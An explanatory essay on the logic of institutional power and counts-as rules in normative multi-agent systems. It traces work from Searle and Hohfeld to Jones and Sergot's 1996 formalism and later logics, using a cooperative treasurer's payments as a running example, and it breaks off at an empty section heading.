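# Institutional power and counts-as rules in normative multi-agent systems

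## What is institutional power, and how does it differ from ability and permission?

An institution's rules give particular people institutional power, which is the capacity to change facts within that institution by performing a certain act. A registrar marries a couple by speaking a formula and signing a register. The owner of a house transfers it to somebody else by signing a deed. Nearly anyone could physically perform these acts, but they have their effect only when the right person performs them in the right form.

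Lawyers have long been interested in such powers. Jeremy Bentham analysed them in a work that was not published until 1945. In the twentieth century, philosophers took up the related question of how some facts, such as marriages, debts and borders, can exist only because people have rules for them. Logicians followed in 1996, when Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published the first formal treatment, and computer scientists who build normative multi-agent systems have since taken up the subject. A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, called agents, that act independently and interact with one another, for instance by bidding in an auction. It is normative when explicit rules govern what the agents do and the agents may be able to break them. The designer must specify both what each agent ought to do and what each agent's messages bring about, such as whether a particular agent closes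 the auction by sending "sold".

The study of institutional power depends on the difference between being entitled to decide for a group and merely having the means to force a decision through. Measures of power in AI safety research mostly concern the second, how much an agent can achieve from its current position, whatever the rules. To judge whether the logic of institutions can supply what those measures leave out, we first need to know what an institutional power is.

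### Brute facts, institutional facts and counts-as rules

Most of the field has borrowed its vocabulary from the American philosopher John Searle, who divides facts into two levels: brute facts, which hold without any institution, and institutional facts, which hold only because of one. In his exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), Barry Smith gives the existence of the Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one.

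A rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C" connects brute facts to institutional ones. Searle calls it a constitutive rule and contrasts it with a regulative rule, which obliges, permits or forbids. In *Constitutive Rules*, he says that regulative rules govern behaviour that existed before them, while constitutive rules make new behaviour possible. A speed limit is regulative because people can drive at forty without it, whereas nobody could checkmate anybody without the rules of chess. Davide Grossi and Andrew Jones use the checkmate example in their chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues. A list of the squares on which the pieces stand completely describes the position, and this is the brute fact. That the position is checkmate is a further fact, which follows from the squares only given the rules.

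Marriage shows the role of context more clearly than chess does, since people rarely move chess pieces outside a game. When an officer declares, by the power vested in her by a state, that two people are husband and wife, the declaration counts as a marriage under that state's law. If an actor says the same sentence on stage, it does not count as a marriage. The X in a counts-as rule may also be an institutional fact itself. The declaration works only if the speaker is an officer, and an earlier act under another rule made her one.

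The legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that a legal code could in principle do without such rules, as Grossi and Jones report. Suppose a code recognises five ways of becoming the owner of a thing and attaches four consequences to owning it. With the word "owner", the drafter can write nine rules, five leading into ownership and four leading out. Without it, the drafter would need a rule for each pairing of a way with a consequence, twenty in all, but the code would have the same practical effect. Ross concluded that "ownership" was an empty word and a technique of presentation, a view of its meaning that Grossi and Jones decline to endorse. Hans Kelsen similarly held that a rule conferring a legal power is only a fragment of a rule imposing a duty. Hart (1972), in *Bentham on Legal Powers*, rejects this and insists that the two kinds of rule differ. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and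 institutional facts*, replies to Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala that they are mistaken to reduce constitutive rules to regulative ones. Ross's example shows that the shorter code needs institutional terms, but it leaves open whether anything exists that the longer code would miss. Powers can be distinguished from permissions without settling that question, because even the longer code would have to separate the acts that trigger the consequences from the acts that do not.

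A single counts-as rule does not make an institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives the example of a child who collects pebbles on a beach and uses them as money, exchanging each one with his mother for a lolly. The practice fits Searle's formula, but it is not a monetary institution, even if several children join in. On the entry's account, an institution that is also an organisation consists of a structure of roles, which are positions with tasks and rules that apply to whoever holds them.

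### A cooperative and its treasurer

Suppose seven people run a cooperative with one bank account and elect one of themselves as treasurer. A payment order that the treasurer signs counts as a payment by the cooperative. She signs orders on the bank's website with a password. The members have forbidden her to sign orders above 1,000 euros, but if she signs one anyway, it still counts as a payment by the cooperative.

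Under counts-as rules, winning the election makes someone treasurer, and the treasurer's signature counts as making a payment. The limit of 1,000 euros is a regulative rule. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich (2023), in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, note, following Hart, that a legal power generally has three dimensions: who qualifies to hold it, how the holder must perform the act, and which rights and duties the act can create or change. The members could instead have written the limit into the third dimension, so that the treasurer had no power to pay more than 1,000 euros and signing a larger order would not make a payment. "The treasurer may not sign for more than 1,000 euros" naturally expresses either arrangement, so anyone who turns a rule book into a program has to find out which one its drafters meant.

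Lawyers describe the treasurer's position in terms that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld worked out more than a century ago. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) sorted the different meanings of the overused word "right" into pairs, each pair being one relation seen from its two ends. If I have a claim against you, you have a duty to me, and if I have a power over you, you have a liability. In Hart's restatement, a person has a legal power whenever he can change another person's legal position by some voluntary act, and the other person has a liability to have it changed. Liability in this sense does not imply blame or debt, and a person can be liable to become richer. The opposite of a power is a disability, and when one person has a disability, the other has an immunity.

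Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, uses jury service to illustrate the pairing. A US state can summon its registered citizens as jurors, which puts a duty on them. Some citizens have a ground of exemption, and so an immunity. Markovich, a Hungarian, has no liability to be summoned, and no US state has the power to summon her. In the cooperative, the treasurer has a power and the cooperative has the corresponding liability, because her signature can spend its money without a further vote. The supplier she pays also has a liability, because payment extinguishes his claim. The other six members have a disability regarding payments, and the cooperative is immune to any payment orders they sign.

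Hohfeld's notion of power differs slightly from Searle's, and Markovich locates the difference in whom the power concerns. For Hohfeld, a power is always one party's ability to change another's position. The result of a counts-as rule is general, so once a registrar has declared a couple married, everyone recognises the marriage. Logicians use "institutional power" in Searle's sense, though a payment or a marriage also changes many Hohfeldian relations between particular people.

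Each notion alone is also too broad. Hohfeld's power is an ability to change legal relations by some course of conduct, which *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* presents as a broad conception. It may cover a vandal who breaks a shop window and so acquires a duty to pay for it. His conduct has changed a legal relation, but it would be odd to say that the law had empowered him. *Legal Power* uses theft to show a similar problem with Searle's idea that constitutive rules create new forms of behaviour. Theft presupposes ownership, an institutional concept, yet nobody has a legal power to steal. A rule that makes an act count as a wrong therefore does not confer a power to commit it. An institutional power requires a rule that designates an act as a person's way of producing the change, as the cooperative's rule does with the treasurer's signature.

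### Where ability, permission and power come apart

Ability is what a person can bring about in practice, whatever the rules. Permission is the absence of a prohibition. Institutional power is distinct from both, and from the two combined. The three are easy to confuse because in a well-run office they come together, as when a treasurer receives the password, the authority and the members' permission at once. The table shows how they differ.

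| Case | Ability: can this person move the money? | Permission: do the rules leave the act open? | Power: does this person's signed order count as a payment by the cooperative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treasurer signs an order for 300 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief with her password sends himself 600 euros | Yes | No | No |
| The treasurer, locked out of the account, has a bill of 300 euros to settle | No | Yes | Yes |
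| The treasurer signs an order for 1,400 euros | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ordinary member writes "pay the miller 300 euros" on a slip and signs it | No | Yes | No |

The thief's case is more complicated because a bank balance is itself an institutional fact. Under the bank's terms, an instruction that arrives with the correct password may well count as the customer's instruction. If so, the thief succeeds in the context of the bank but fails in the context of the cooperative, whose rule covers only the treasurer's signature. Sileno and colleagues observe that some abilities exist independently of an institution, either because they are physical or because another institution provides them. From the cooperative's side, the power that the bank's rules give a password-holder is just another ability, like being able to pick a lock.

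Influence is a subtler form of ability without power. Suppose a member badgers the treasurer until she signs. The payment is valid and the member brought it about, but the treasurer made it by signing. Jones and Sergot make the same point about marriage in a passage that Grossi and Jones quote. Inducing an officiant to perform the ceremony does not give a person the power to marry the couple. If power is measured by outcomes, the member and the treasurer may look much alike.

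The treasurer keeps her office when she loses the password, because the members have not voted her out. She still has the power to sign but cannot exercise it until the bank restores her access. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, gives the reverse example of a minor who can speak the vows as clearly as an adult but cannot marry, because the law requires the age of majority. According to COHUBICOL, legal powers differ from political, physical and technological power in that they create new institutional facts.

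The 1,400-euro order shows that someone can have a power without permission to use it. The supplier has been paid and no longer has a claim. The members can reproach the treasurer or vote her out, but they cannot treat the order as though she had never signed it. Sileno and colleagues cite a well-known case of the same kind from canon law. A man ordained as a priest keeps his sacramental powers when he leaves the priesthood, but he is no longer allowed to use them. Any sacrament he performs afterwards is forbidden but still takes effect.

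The logician David Makinson concluded in 1986 that power, in the sense of legal capacity, reduces neither to permission nor to the "can" of practical possibility, and Marek Sergot restates this in his chapter of Gabbay and colleagues' handbook. A person can have the power to effect a marriage without having permission to exercise it or any practical possibility of doing so. Markovich reports Makinson's related point that someone who acts without permission has to expect a sanction, while someone who acts without power has not performed the act at all. The member who signed the slip has therefore not paid the miller. A person can also both fail to perform the act and face a sanction, like the thief, who made no payment on the cooperative's behalf and may go to prison.

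Lawyers use "power" for both permissions and institutional powers. On Bentham's analysis, as Hart explains it, a policeman's power of arrest is essentially a permission to lay hands on people whom others have a duty to leave alone. A court's power to make an order fits the counts-as pattern much better. When a rule book gives an officer "the power to" do something, the phrase alone does not show whether the rule lifts a prohibition or gives the act an effect that it would otherwise lack.

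### Allowed and enabled

Sileno and colleagues argue that computer systems with normative vocabulary generally treat permission to perform an action on the system as identical to the power to perform it. Their examples are the privileges that an administrator grants to users of a MySQL database, the "Permit" result in XACML, a language for writing access rules, and the "allow" lines in the configuration of an Apache web server. A database user with the privilege to alter a table can do so, and a user without it gets an error message. There is no way to record that a user's change would take effect even though she ought not to make it.

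Such a scheme cannot represent an order that the treasurer is able to place but forbidden to place. If the bank's website enforces a cap of 1,000 euros, she cannot overspend. If it enforces no cap, nothing in the software marks the larger order as forbidden. Making forbidden actions impossible, as access control is meant to do, seems right for a table of salaries, but the members of a cooperative may have good reason to leave them possible. Suppliers can then rely on the treasurer's signature without studying the internal rules, and she can replace a broken oven on a Sunday and explain the expense the next day.

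Sometimes a designer cannot make a prohibited act impossible. Sileno and colleagues describe markets on digital infrastructure, where the software checks each transaction beforehand but people recognise a fraudulent scheme only afterwards, partly because some of it takes place outside the system. This example is about ability at least as much as power, since the infrastructure enables a pattern of trades that no rule counts as an act of any kind. The former priest is a clearer example of power. Newer policy languages such as Symboleo and eFLINT represent powers as well as obligations and permissions.

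The same paper also gives an account of why institutions create powers. Sileno and colleagues deliberately simplify an institution to a single agent that has desires and distributes abilities to satisfy them. Under one of their rules, if the institution desires a condition that does not hold and that no available act would bring about, it should desire an act that would create the ability to bring it about. For example, if the cooperative wants its suppliers paid and nobody can pay them, but an election would produce somebody who can, it should want to hold an election. A companion rule weighs against removing the ability once it exists.

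The scheme also explains how permission and power depend on each other. A person who is free to marry or not to marry needs the power to marry, because even if nobody stops her from speaking the words, they have no effect unless the institution treats them as a marriage. When the three researchers encoded their rules as a program and stated that a certain marriage was optional and that an authority could create the power to enter into it, the program derived that the authority should create that power.

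In a second test, both the person concerned, x, and an outsider, y, could bring about x's marriage, y perhaps by force. The program correctly derived a prohibition on y, but wrongly derived one on x too. The error comes from a rule that makes an act undesired whenever the institution does not positively want its outcome and another act could produce the same outcome. Both acts meet these conditions. In the cooperative, if the members neither required nor opposed a payment, the program would likewise prohibit both the treasurer and the thief from making it. The researchers acknowledge that their formalism cannot yet distinguish legitimate from illegitimate actors, and leave the problem to future work.

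"Legitimate" in that remark means roughly "the right person for this act", but the word can also mean more than that. An act is valid when it has its institutional effect because the actor held the power and followed the procedure. Legitimacy concerns how power is held and used. A power-holder is normatively legitimate if she is justified in holding the power and in using it as she does, and descriptively legitimate if people believe she is justified. The treasurer's order for 1,400 euros is valid even if half the members regard her as a usurper. Their view would weaken her descriptive legitimacy, and whether they are right is a question of normative legitimacy.

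## How did Jones and Sergot formalise power as a counts-as conditional?

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot worked on the logic of duties before they formalised institutional power. In 1992 they used the theory of normative positions, which the Swedish logicians Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl developed, to specify security requirements for computer systems. The theory describes what each agent must, may and must not bring about, but it cannot express that a treasurer's signature makes a payment. Their 1996 paper, *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*, provides a way to express this.

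### Duties and actions without powers

The theory of normative positions has two operators. O stands for obligation, and O F reads "it ought to be that F". A rule book permits F if it does not oblige anyone to prevent F. E_x stands for action, and E_x F reads "x brings it about that F". Let t be the treasurer, and let "payment" mean "the miller has his 300 euros from the cooperative". Then O E_t(payment) means that the treasurer ought to see to it that the miller gets his money.

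Logicians disagree about some of the rules for E_x, but Governatori and Rotolo's *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency* lists a few that almost all accept. If x brings F about, then F is the case. Nobody brings about a logical truth, such as that the miller either has his money or does not. If x brings about F and x brings about G, then x brings about both together. If two sentences are logically equivalent, bringing about one is bringing about the other. The operator represents who produced a result, but not how or when.

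The treasurer can bring it about that the miller has the money, bring it about that he lacks it, or do neither. A rule book may permit or forbid each of these, but it cannot consistently forbid all three. This leaves seven combinations, which are Lindahl's positions for a single agent. Sergot (2013), in *Normative Positions*, generalises the method to more agents and finer descriptions. He concludes that no fixed list of basic types could cover every normative relation between two agents, and calls the theory an important but limited part of a formal treatment.

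None of the seven positions is a power. The treasurer and an ordinary member have the same permission to produce a signed order, but only the treasurer's order results in payment. The ordinary "if" of propositional logic can't capture this difference. A conditional such as "if the treasurer signs, the cooperative pays" is true whenever its first half is false, so any member who never signed an order would have the power to pay the miller.

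Even within its own subject, the theory seems to need a notion of power. O E_t(payment) expresses the treasurer's duty to pay but not to whom the treasurer owes it. David Makinson suggested that x has an obligation to y if y has the power to start legal action against x if x breaches it. Sergot points out that people can generally start legal action against those who owe them nothing, even on frivolous grounds. The unpaid miller differs from someone who sues frivolously in having some expectation of success, but Sergot thinks it very far from clear how to characterise that expectation.

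### A conditional for each institution

Jones and Sergot's new connective is a double arrow with a subscript. A ⇒_s B reads "A counts as B in institution s". Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, quote the paper's explanation, according to which A is "a sufficient condition to guarantee" that the institution creates some state of affairs, usually a normative one. A power is a conditional of this kind with a person's act on the left and the institution's act on the right:

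E_x A ⇒_s E_s F

If x is a registrar, A might be that someone has performed the wedding ritual, and F that the couple are married. The right-hand side has E_s because the state makes the marriage, while the registrar performs the act that guarantees it. For other powers, it is more natural to name the same person on both sides. Governatori and Rotolo write E_i A ⇒_s E_i B, which suits an auction, where a bidder who raises his hand counts as making a bid.

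The second new symbol is D_s. Jones and Sergot read D_s F as "it is a constraint of institution s that F", or more loosely, F holds as far as s is concerned. Three principles govern it:

- Every logical truth holds as far as s is concerned.
- If "if F then G" and F both hold as far as s is concerned, so does G.
- A contradiction never holds as far as s is concerned.

Logicians call an operator with these properties a KD modality. D_s F does not imply F, so the cooperative's books may show that the miller has his money when he does not.

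Two schemata connect the double arrow to D_s:

(A ⇒_s B) → D_s(A → B)

(A ⇒_s B) → (A → D_s A)

Under the first schema, every counts-as rule of an institution implies an ordinary "if" that holds as far as the institution is concerned. The reverse does not follow, since other conditionals also hold there, such as the relations of logical, causal and deontic consequence that Jones and Sergot mention. In the cooperative, for example, it may hold that a member who breaks the oven ought to replace it, but breaking the oven does not count as replacing it.

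Under the second schema, if a fact is the left-hand side of a counts-as rule and is true, it also holds as far as the institution is concerned. The treasurer's signing of an order is such a fact, but the colour of her ink is not, unless a rule attaches a consequence to it.

### One payment, line by line

Let c be the cooperative, and let "order" mean "there is a signed order to pay the miller 300 euros". The derivation starts from one rule and one fact.

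| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E_t(order) ⇒_c E_c(payment) | The members' rule: the treasurer's signing counts as the cooperative's paying |
| 2 | E_t(order) | She signs |
| 3 | D_c E_t(order) | Lines 1 and 2, by the second schema |
| 4 | D_c(E_t(order) → E_c(payment)) | Line 1, by the first schema |
| 5 | D_c E_c(payment) | Lines 3 and 4, by the second principle for D_c |
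| 6 | D_c(payment) | Line 5, because whoever brings something about succeeds |

Grossi and Jones call this pattern institutional detachment and illustrate it with a marriage. Both schemata are necessary, because the second turns the signature from a mere fact about the world into one with standing in the cooperative, and the first gives that standing an effect.

Line 6 means that the cooperative has paid under its own rules. The derivation does not show whether the miller can spend the money, because D_c(payment) does not imply payment.

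Now suppose that a thief, h, uses the treasurer's password to produce an order, so that E_h(order) is true. The rule in line 1 still exists, but its left-hand side is E_t(order), and the treasurer has done nothing. No rule of the cooperative has E_h(order) on its left, so the second schema gives us nothing to put in line 3. Line 4 still holds, but there is nothing to apply it to. The derivation for the ordinary member's slip also fails at line 3.

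The thief's case shows only that we cannot derive that the cooperative has paid. We cannot derive that it has *not* paid either, since a different rule might establish the payment. To conclude that it has not paid, an auditor has to assume that her list of rules is complete.

The case also shows why the action operator belongs on the left. The bank, b, may have a rule that a signed order counts as an instruction to transfer the money, without specifying who must produce the order. In symbols, this is order ⇒_b E_b(transfer). The thief's order satisfies this rule, so D_b(transfer) follows. This causes no contradiction, because D_b and D_c are different operators.

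### Which inferences hold

Jones and Sergot laid down principles for the double arrow without defining it in simpler terms. They defended these principles with examples of how people reason about institutions. The least controversial principle lets us replace either side of a rule with a logically equivalent sentence.

Two more principles combine rules. If the treasurer's signature counts as a payment and so does her deputy's, then "the treasurer or her deputy signs" also counts as a payment. If her signature counts as a payment and also as a receipt for the miller's flour, then it counts as a payment and a receipt together.

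They also accept transitivity, so if A counts as B and B counts as C in the same institution, A counts as C. They base this on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of conventional generation, in which a person does one thing by doing another because a rule connects the two. For example, a bidder makes a bid by raising his hand, and by making the bid he takes on whatever status the auction's rules attach to it. Transitivity also explains why Alf Ross's shorter code has the same practical effect as the longer one, since chaining the shorter code's rules recovers every rule of the longer one. Later logicians have questioned transitivity more than the other principles.

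Strengthening the antecedent is the pattern that would take us from "A counts as B" to "A and C together count as B". It seems harmless, and classical logic allows it for the ordinary "if". Jones and Sergot reject it because of cases like that of the member, m, who badgers the treasurer into signing. The member's act is E_m E_t(order), and since bringing something about implies that it happens, this is logically equivalent to "the treasurer signs, and m brings it about that she signs". If we could strengthen the antecedent, we could add the second clause to the left of the treasurer's rule, replace the whole by its equivalent, and arrive at

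E_m E_t(order) ⇒_c E_c(payment)

which gives the badgering member a power to pay the miller. As the paper puts it, "Institutional power is not transferable in that way."

They also reject weakening the consequent, which the ordinary "if" allows. Suppose x's declaration "I pronounce you man and wife" counts as guaranteeing that the institution marries a and b. In a passage that Sileno, Boer and van Engers quote, Jones and Sergot say it would be bizarre to conclude that the declaration also counts as guaranteeing that either Nixon is impeached or the institution marries a and b.

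Both rejected patterns still hold under D_s, because D_s allows every ordinary logical inference. Once the institution has married the couple, then according to the institution, either Nixon is impeached or the couple are married. Though odd, this is harmless if D_s covers everything that follows from the institution's constraints, but it is a defect if D_s is supposed to list the institution's own facts. Governatori and Rotolo want the second reading. They hold that an institutional bid should not produce the institutional fact that someone has bid or drunk some water, so they adopt a weaker operator.

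Reflexivity is the pattern in which everything counts as itself, A ⇒_s A. Grossi and Jones do not list it among the principles of the 1996 logic, and adding it would remove the difference between what is true and what is true in the institution. By the second schema, A ⇒_s A gives A → D_s A for every sentence A, so every truth would hold as far as the cooperative is concerned, including truths unrelated to it. The cooperative could also never be mistaken. If it held, as far as the cooperative is concerned, that the miller had his money when he did not, it would also hold that he did not have it, and the third principle for D_s excludes contradictions.

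### Exceptions and conflicts

Governatori and Rotolo say that the 1996 conditional is defeasible, meaning that further information can defeat it. In their example, raising a hand counts as making a bid, but not if the bidder also scratches his head. The logic fits this reading to the extent that it lacks strengthening of the antecedent, so the rule about raising a hand does not imply a rule about raising a hand and scratching one's head.

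However, a man who raises his hand and scratches his head has still raised his hand, so the second schema applies and we can derive that he has made a bid in the auction. Scratching his head affects which rules we can derive, but not whether he has made a bid.

Adding an exception to the rules makes the problem worse. If the auctioneer adds that raising a hand while scratching one's head counts as *not* bidding, then anyone who does both has bid and not bid as far as the auction is concerned. Since D_s excludes contradictions, the rules alone imply that nobody ever does both. Similarly, if two officers have powers to produce opposite results, the logic makes it impossible for both to act, whereas a real institution would have a rule about whose act prevails. Governatori and Rotolo's own logic ranks rules by priority, so that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one.

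I think this is the most serious technical weakness of the 1996 system as a tool for drafting rules, because nearly every real power has exceptions. The drafter can write all the exceptions into the left-hand side from the start ("signs, and nobody is threatening her, and the account is open..."), but only if she knows them all in advance.

### Permission, office and the force of the rules

The formula O ¬E_t(large order) expresses the members' ban on the treasurer's larger orders, where "large order" means a signed order for 1,400 euros. If her power covers orders of any size, the derivation for the large order has the same six lines as the one for 300 euros, and O appears in none of them. The prohibition is therefore consistent with the payment, and nothing about permission follows from a power.

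Offices cause a less obvious difficulty. Line 1 of the derivation names the treasurer as a person, but the members gave the power to whoever holds the office. A more faithful rule would be that if t is treasurer and t signs, the cooperative pays. But an election only gives us D_c(t is treasurer), and the second schema needs the whole left-hand side to be true outright. Only the signing is, so the derivation stops. It can continue if the cooperative has another rule with only the signing on its left, for instance that signing counts as submitting an order. Then the signing also holds under D_c, as t's being treasurer already does, and the first schema yields the payment. Anyone who formalises a chain of appointments has to check for gaps of this kind.

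In *Count-as Conditionals*, Yamada asks whether discussions of these rules pay enough attention to the difference between a particular context and a type of context. "In an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid" concerns a type, whereas a bid that a man made this morning by raising his hand belongs to one particular sale. If the subscript s names the type, two sales on the same day share a single D_s, and their results could contradict each other. If s names the particular sale, the logic needs a way to apply the general rule to each new sale. To address this, Yamada models contexts with channel theory, a mathematical account of how information flows between situations.

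Jones later defended starting from a logic of this kind. Jones, Artikis and Pitt (2012), in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticise a model by Nir Oren and colleagues in which a power is a record whose fields include a list of "mandators". If the list contains "professor", any professor can exercise the power, for instance to oblige a student to write a conference paper. Jones and colleagues object that the model does not explain what it means to be able to exercise a power, and relies instead on the English meaning of "mandator". The principles in the 1996 paper at least settle some disputed cases, such as whether the badgering member has a power, which a bare list of names does not, although the paper also leaves its double arrow undefined and so might seem open to the same objection. Jones and colleagues accept that a working system may need to simplify the concept,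 provided that its designers know what they have left out.

Legitimacy is a harder problem because the logic takes an institution's rules as given. Suppose the thief declares an institution of his own, h*, with the rule that his signature counts as the cooperative's paying. When he signs, the same six steps show that the cooperative has paid as far as h* is concerned. Nothing in the logic ranks c above h*. The members would say that c has a claim on them because they founded it and accept its rules, while nobody but the thief accepts the rules of h*. In the 1996 logic, the subscript only labels the institution, so the reasons for obeying it have to come from outside the logic. Emiliano Lorini and colleagues later built acceptance by an institution's members into the conditional, which earlier work on classification had neglected, according to Grossi and Jones.

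## What do the later logics of counts-as disagree about?

In 1996, Jones and Sergot laid down principles for their double arrow without defining it. Some later logicians define counts-as in simpler terms, while others also take it as basic. They agree on a small core. The five formal conditionals that Grossi and Jones compare all keep the 1996 principles for replacing equivalent sentences and for combining two rules that share a left-hand or a right-hand side. Logicians disagree about what kind of statement a counts-as rule is, whether it can have exceptions, whose attitude it expresses, and how it leads from a physical act to an institutional result.

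### Classifying and constituting

"Bicycles count as vehicles" seems to sort things into kinds, while "the treasurer's signature counts as a payment" seems to create something. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, start from sorting and reach creation by adding conditions. They treat a context c as a set of possible situations. [c]F means that F is true in every situation in c, and [U]F means that F is true in every situation whatever, inside c or outside it. "A counts as B in c" then has three main readings:

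- Classification: [c](A → B). Every A in the context is a B.
- Proper classification: [c](A → B), but not [U](A → B). Every A in the context is a B, and this is not true everywhere.
- Constitution: a proper classification in which "if A then B" also belongs to the list of rules that defines the context. All the listed rules hold in every situation inside c, and at least one of them fails in every situation outside it.

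Sileno and colleagues retell an example of Grossi's that distinguishes mere classification, proper classification and constitutive counts-as. A general norm bans vehicles from public parks, and the rules of the normative system N state that conveyances for people or goods count as vehicles. Bicycles are conveyances with or without N, so "bicycles count as conveyances" is a mere classification. "Bicycles count as vehicles" is a proper classification because it is true in N but not everywhere. It is not constitutive, because it follows from N's rules but is not one of them. "Conveyances count as vehicles" is constitutive because it is one of N's rules.

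If the drafter adds "bicycles count as vehicles" to the list, the ban covers the same things as before, but the sentence is now constitutive. Whether a rule is constitutive in this sense therefore depends on how the rules are written. This distinction is useful to a lawyer deciding which clause to repeal, but less so to a cyclist who wants to know whether the ban applies.

The three readings also give different answers about the member who badgers the treasurer into signing. In every situation where the cooperative's rules hold and he gets her to sign, she signs, and so the cooperative pays. His badgering therefore counts as a payment under plain classification. It also counts as one under proper classification, because outside the cooperative a person could badger a treasurer without any payment following. Only constitution excludes the badgering, because the members never listed a rule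 about it. Strengthening of the antecedent is not a general law of proper classification, but it fails there only when the strengthened conditional is true everywhere, so it still holds in the case that led Jones and Sergot to reject it.

Grossi and colleagues also differ from Jones and Sergot's 1996 logic in what a signature establishes. In the 1996 logic it establishes D_c(payment), meaning that the cooperative has paid as far as the cooperative is concerned. Grossi and colleagues drop the operator, so a signature establishes payment itself in any situation where the cooperative's rules are in force. This is simpler, but the rules can conflict when two institutions use the same word. Suppose the bank's rules make any order with the right password a payment, while the cooperative's rules say that a thief's order is not a payment. If a thief sends an order with the right password, the situation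 cannot satisfy both sets of rules. A modeller who wants both institutions in force at once has to write "payment for the bank" and "payment for the cooperative" as separate terms.

### Rules with exceptions

In the 1996 logic, a rule and its exception together produce a contradiction. Governatori and Rotolo avoid this in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency* by using defeasible logic, in which a theory consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. Strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules can be defeated by contrary evidence, and defeaters can block a conclusion but never support one.

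Grossi and Jones illustrate the approach with a wedding at which the couple threaten the officer with death. The same pattern gives a payment rule with an exception:

- r1: if the treasurer signs an order, the cooperative pays.
- r2: if the treasurer signs an order and somebody is threatening her, the cooperative does not pay.
- r2 outranks r1.

Neither rule is strict, so to conclude that the cooperative has paid, an auditor needs a rule that supports this conclusion and whose conditions she has established. She must also answer every rule against it, either by showing that one of the rule's conditions cannot be established or by finding a stronger applicable rule that supports the conclusion.

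If the treasurer signs and the facts include no threat, r1 applies. Because nothing in the theory supports a threat, the auditor can show that one of r2's conditions is unprovable, and she concludes that the cooperative has paid. If she adds the threat to the facts, r2 applies and no rule outranks it. She must then withdraw her conclusion and can derive that the cooperative has *not* paid. If the members had not ranked the rules, r1 and r2 would block each other and she could draw neither conclusion. The members could also add a rule r3, under which an order that two other members countersign is a payment despite a threat, and rank it above r2.

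The logic also has a formal mark for a conclusion that the theory provably cannot support. The auditor can therefore prove that the rules give no payment for the slip that an ordinary member signed, whereas in the 1996 logic she can only fail to find a derivation. Both results still depend on her list of rules being complete. Because the absence of a recorded threat is enough for a payment, recording a threat on Tuesday can replace Monday's conclusion that a supplier was paid with the conclusion that he never was.

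In Governatori and Rotolo's own example, a company's finance department may leave an invoice to the shipping department, and the goods can go out once a shipping clerk has signed it. Under a stronger rule for special orders, an invoice from the shipping department is not ready, so somebody in finance has to sign.

Their system also works out who produced a result, and its answer depends on the exact form of the rule. Suppose that raising a hand, once the auction has begun, counts as there being an offer. The logic derives the offer from this rule, but attributes it to the bidder only if he also started the auction, which is normally the auctioneer's doing. The drafter can avoid this by splitting the rule in two. Raising a hand then counts as the act of bidding, and the bidder's act of bidding results in an offer. Governatori and Rotolo already use this pair of rules in *A Computational Framework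 for Non-Monotonic Agency, Institutionalised Power and Multi-Agent Systems*, a two-page outline from 2003.

### The system's beliefs and the members' acceptance

If a signature counts as a payment, it must count as one for somebody or something. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre take this to be the normative system as a whole, which they describe as if it were an agent with regulative norms as its goals and constitutive norms as its beliefs. By their definition, p counts as q in context C for the system n if and only if n believes that p and C together have q as a consequence.

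In their running example, a fence around a field counts as making the field somebody's property, and the system has the goal that nobody trespasses on property. The designer could drop this constitutive norm and forbid people to enter fenced fields, and the same acts would be violations. The two designs differ when she wants to open up the fields beside a river. With regulative norms alone, she adds a permission to enter fenced fields near the river. With the constitutive norm, she can either permit people to enter that property or add a rule that a fenced field by the river is not property. The second option also affects every other norm about property, including any she writes later.

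Boella and van der Torre had earlier used a logic in which every sentence follows from itself, so that a fence counted as a fence. They came to regard this as a mistake, because a fence is a brute fact and cannot also be a legal category. They now use input/output logic, in which a set of rules takes in facts and outputs only the rules' conclusions. The constitutive rules take in brute facts and output institutional facts, from which the regulative rules then derive obligations.

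The metaphor is useful because other agents can reason about the system as they reason about each other. A treasurer considering signing an order for 1,400 euros can ask what the system will believe about it and whether it will sanction her. But the system is not a person with private thoughts, and Boella and van der Torre say it exists only because all the agents collectively accept it.

Lorini and colleagues put this acceptance into the logic itself. Grossi and Jones give their basic operator as A_{X:c} F, which reads "all agents in group X, acting as members of institution c, accept that F". In their definition, A counts as B in c when two conditions hold:

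- Every non-empty group of agents, acting as members of c, accepts that if A then B.
- In some institution, some group does not accept it.

The second condition has the same purpose as "not true everywhere" in proper classification. The first is demanding because it covers all 127 non-empty groups that seven people can form, including each person alone. If the member who lost the last vote does not accept, as a member, that the treasurer's signature is a payment, the rule is not in force. The phrase "as members" makes the condition less strict, since she may think the rule foolish in private and still go along with it at meetings.

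The two accounts give different results for a written rule that no current member knows about. Suppose the founders of the cooperative wrote that the oldest member's signature also counts as a payment, and no present member has heard of this rule. Boella and van der Torre can include it among the system's beliefs, and the oldest member can then spend the cooperative's money without knowing it. On the acceptance account, her signature would not count as a payment. Sileno and colleagues describe a similar divide among philosophers of law, which they take from Corrado Roversi. "Rule-positivists" hold that an institution's rules can exist before anybody practises it, while "rule-realists" hold that they exist only as part of the practice. Courts often apply forgotten statutes, which favours the first view for legal systems. The second seems more plausible for a card game among friends.

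Requiring acceptance does not stop a thief from declaring his own institution, in which his signature counts as the cooperative's paying. A group accepts whatever is true in every situation the model assigns to it. If the model assigns no situations to people who never act as members of the thief's institution, they trivially accept everything in it, so the thief's own acceptance is enough to put his rule in force. Whether acceptance could make an institution legitimate is a separate question.

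### From a physical act to an institutional result

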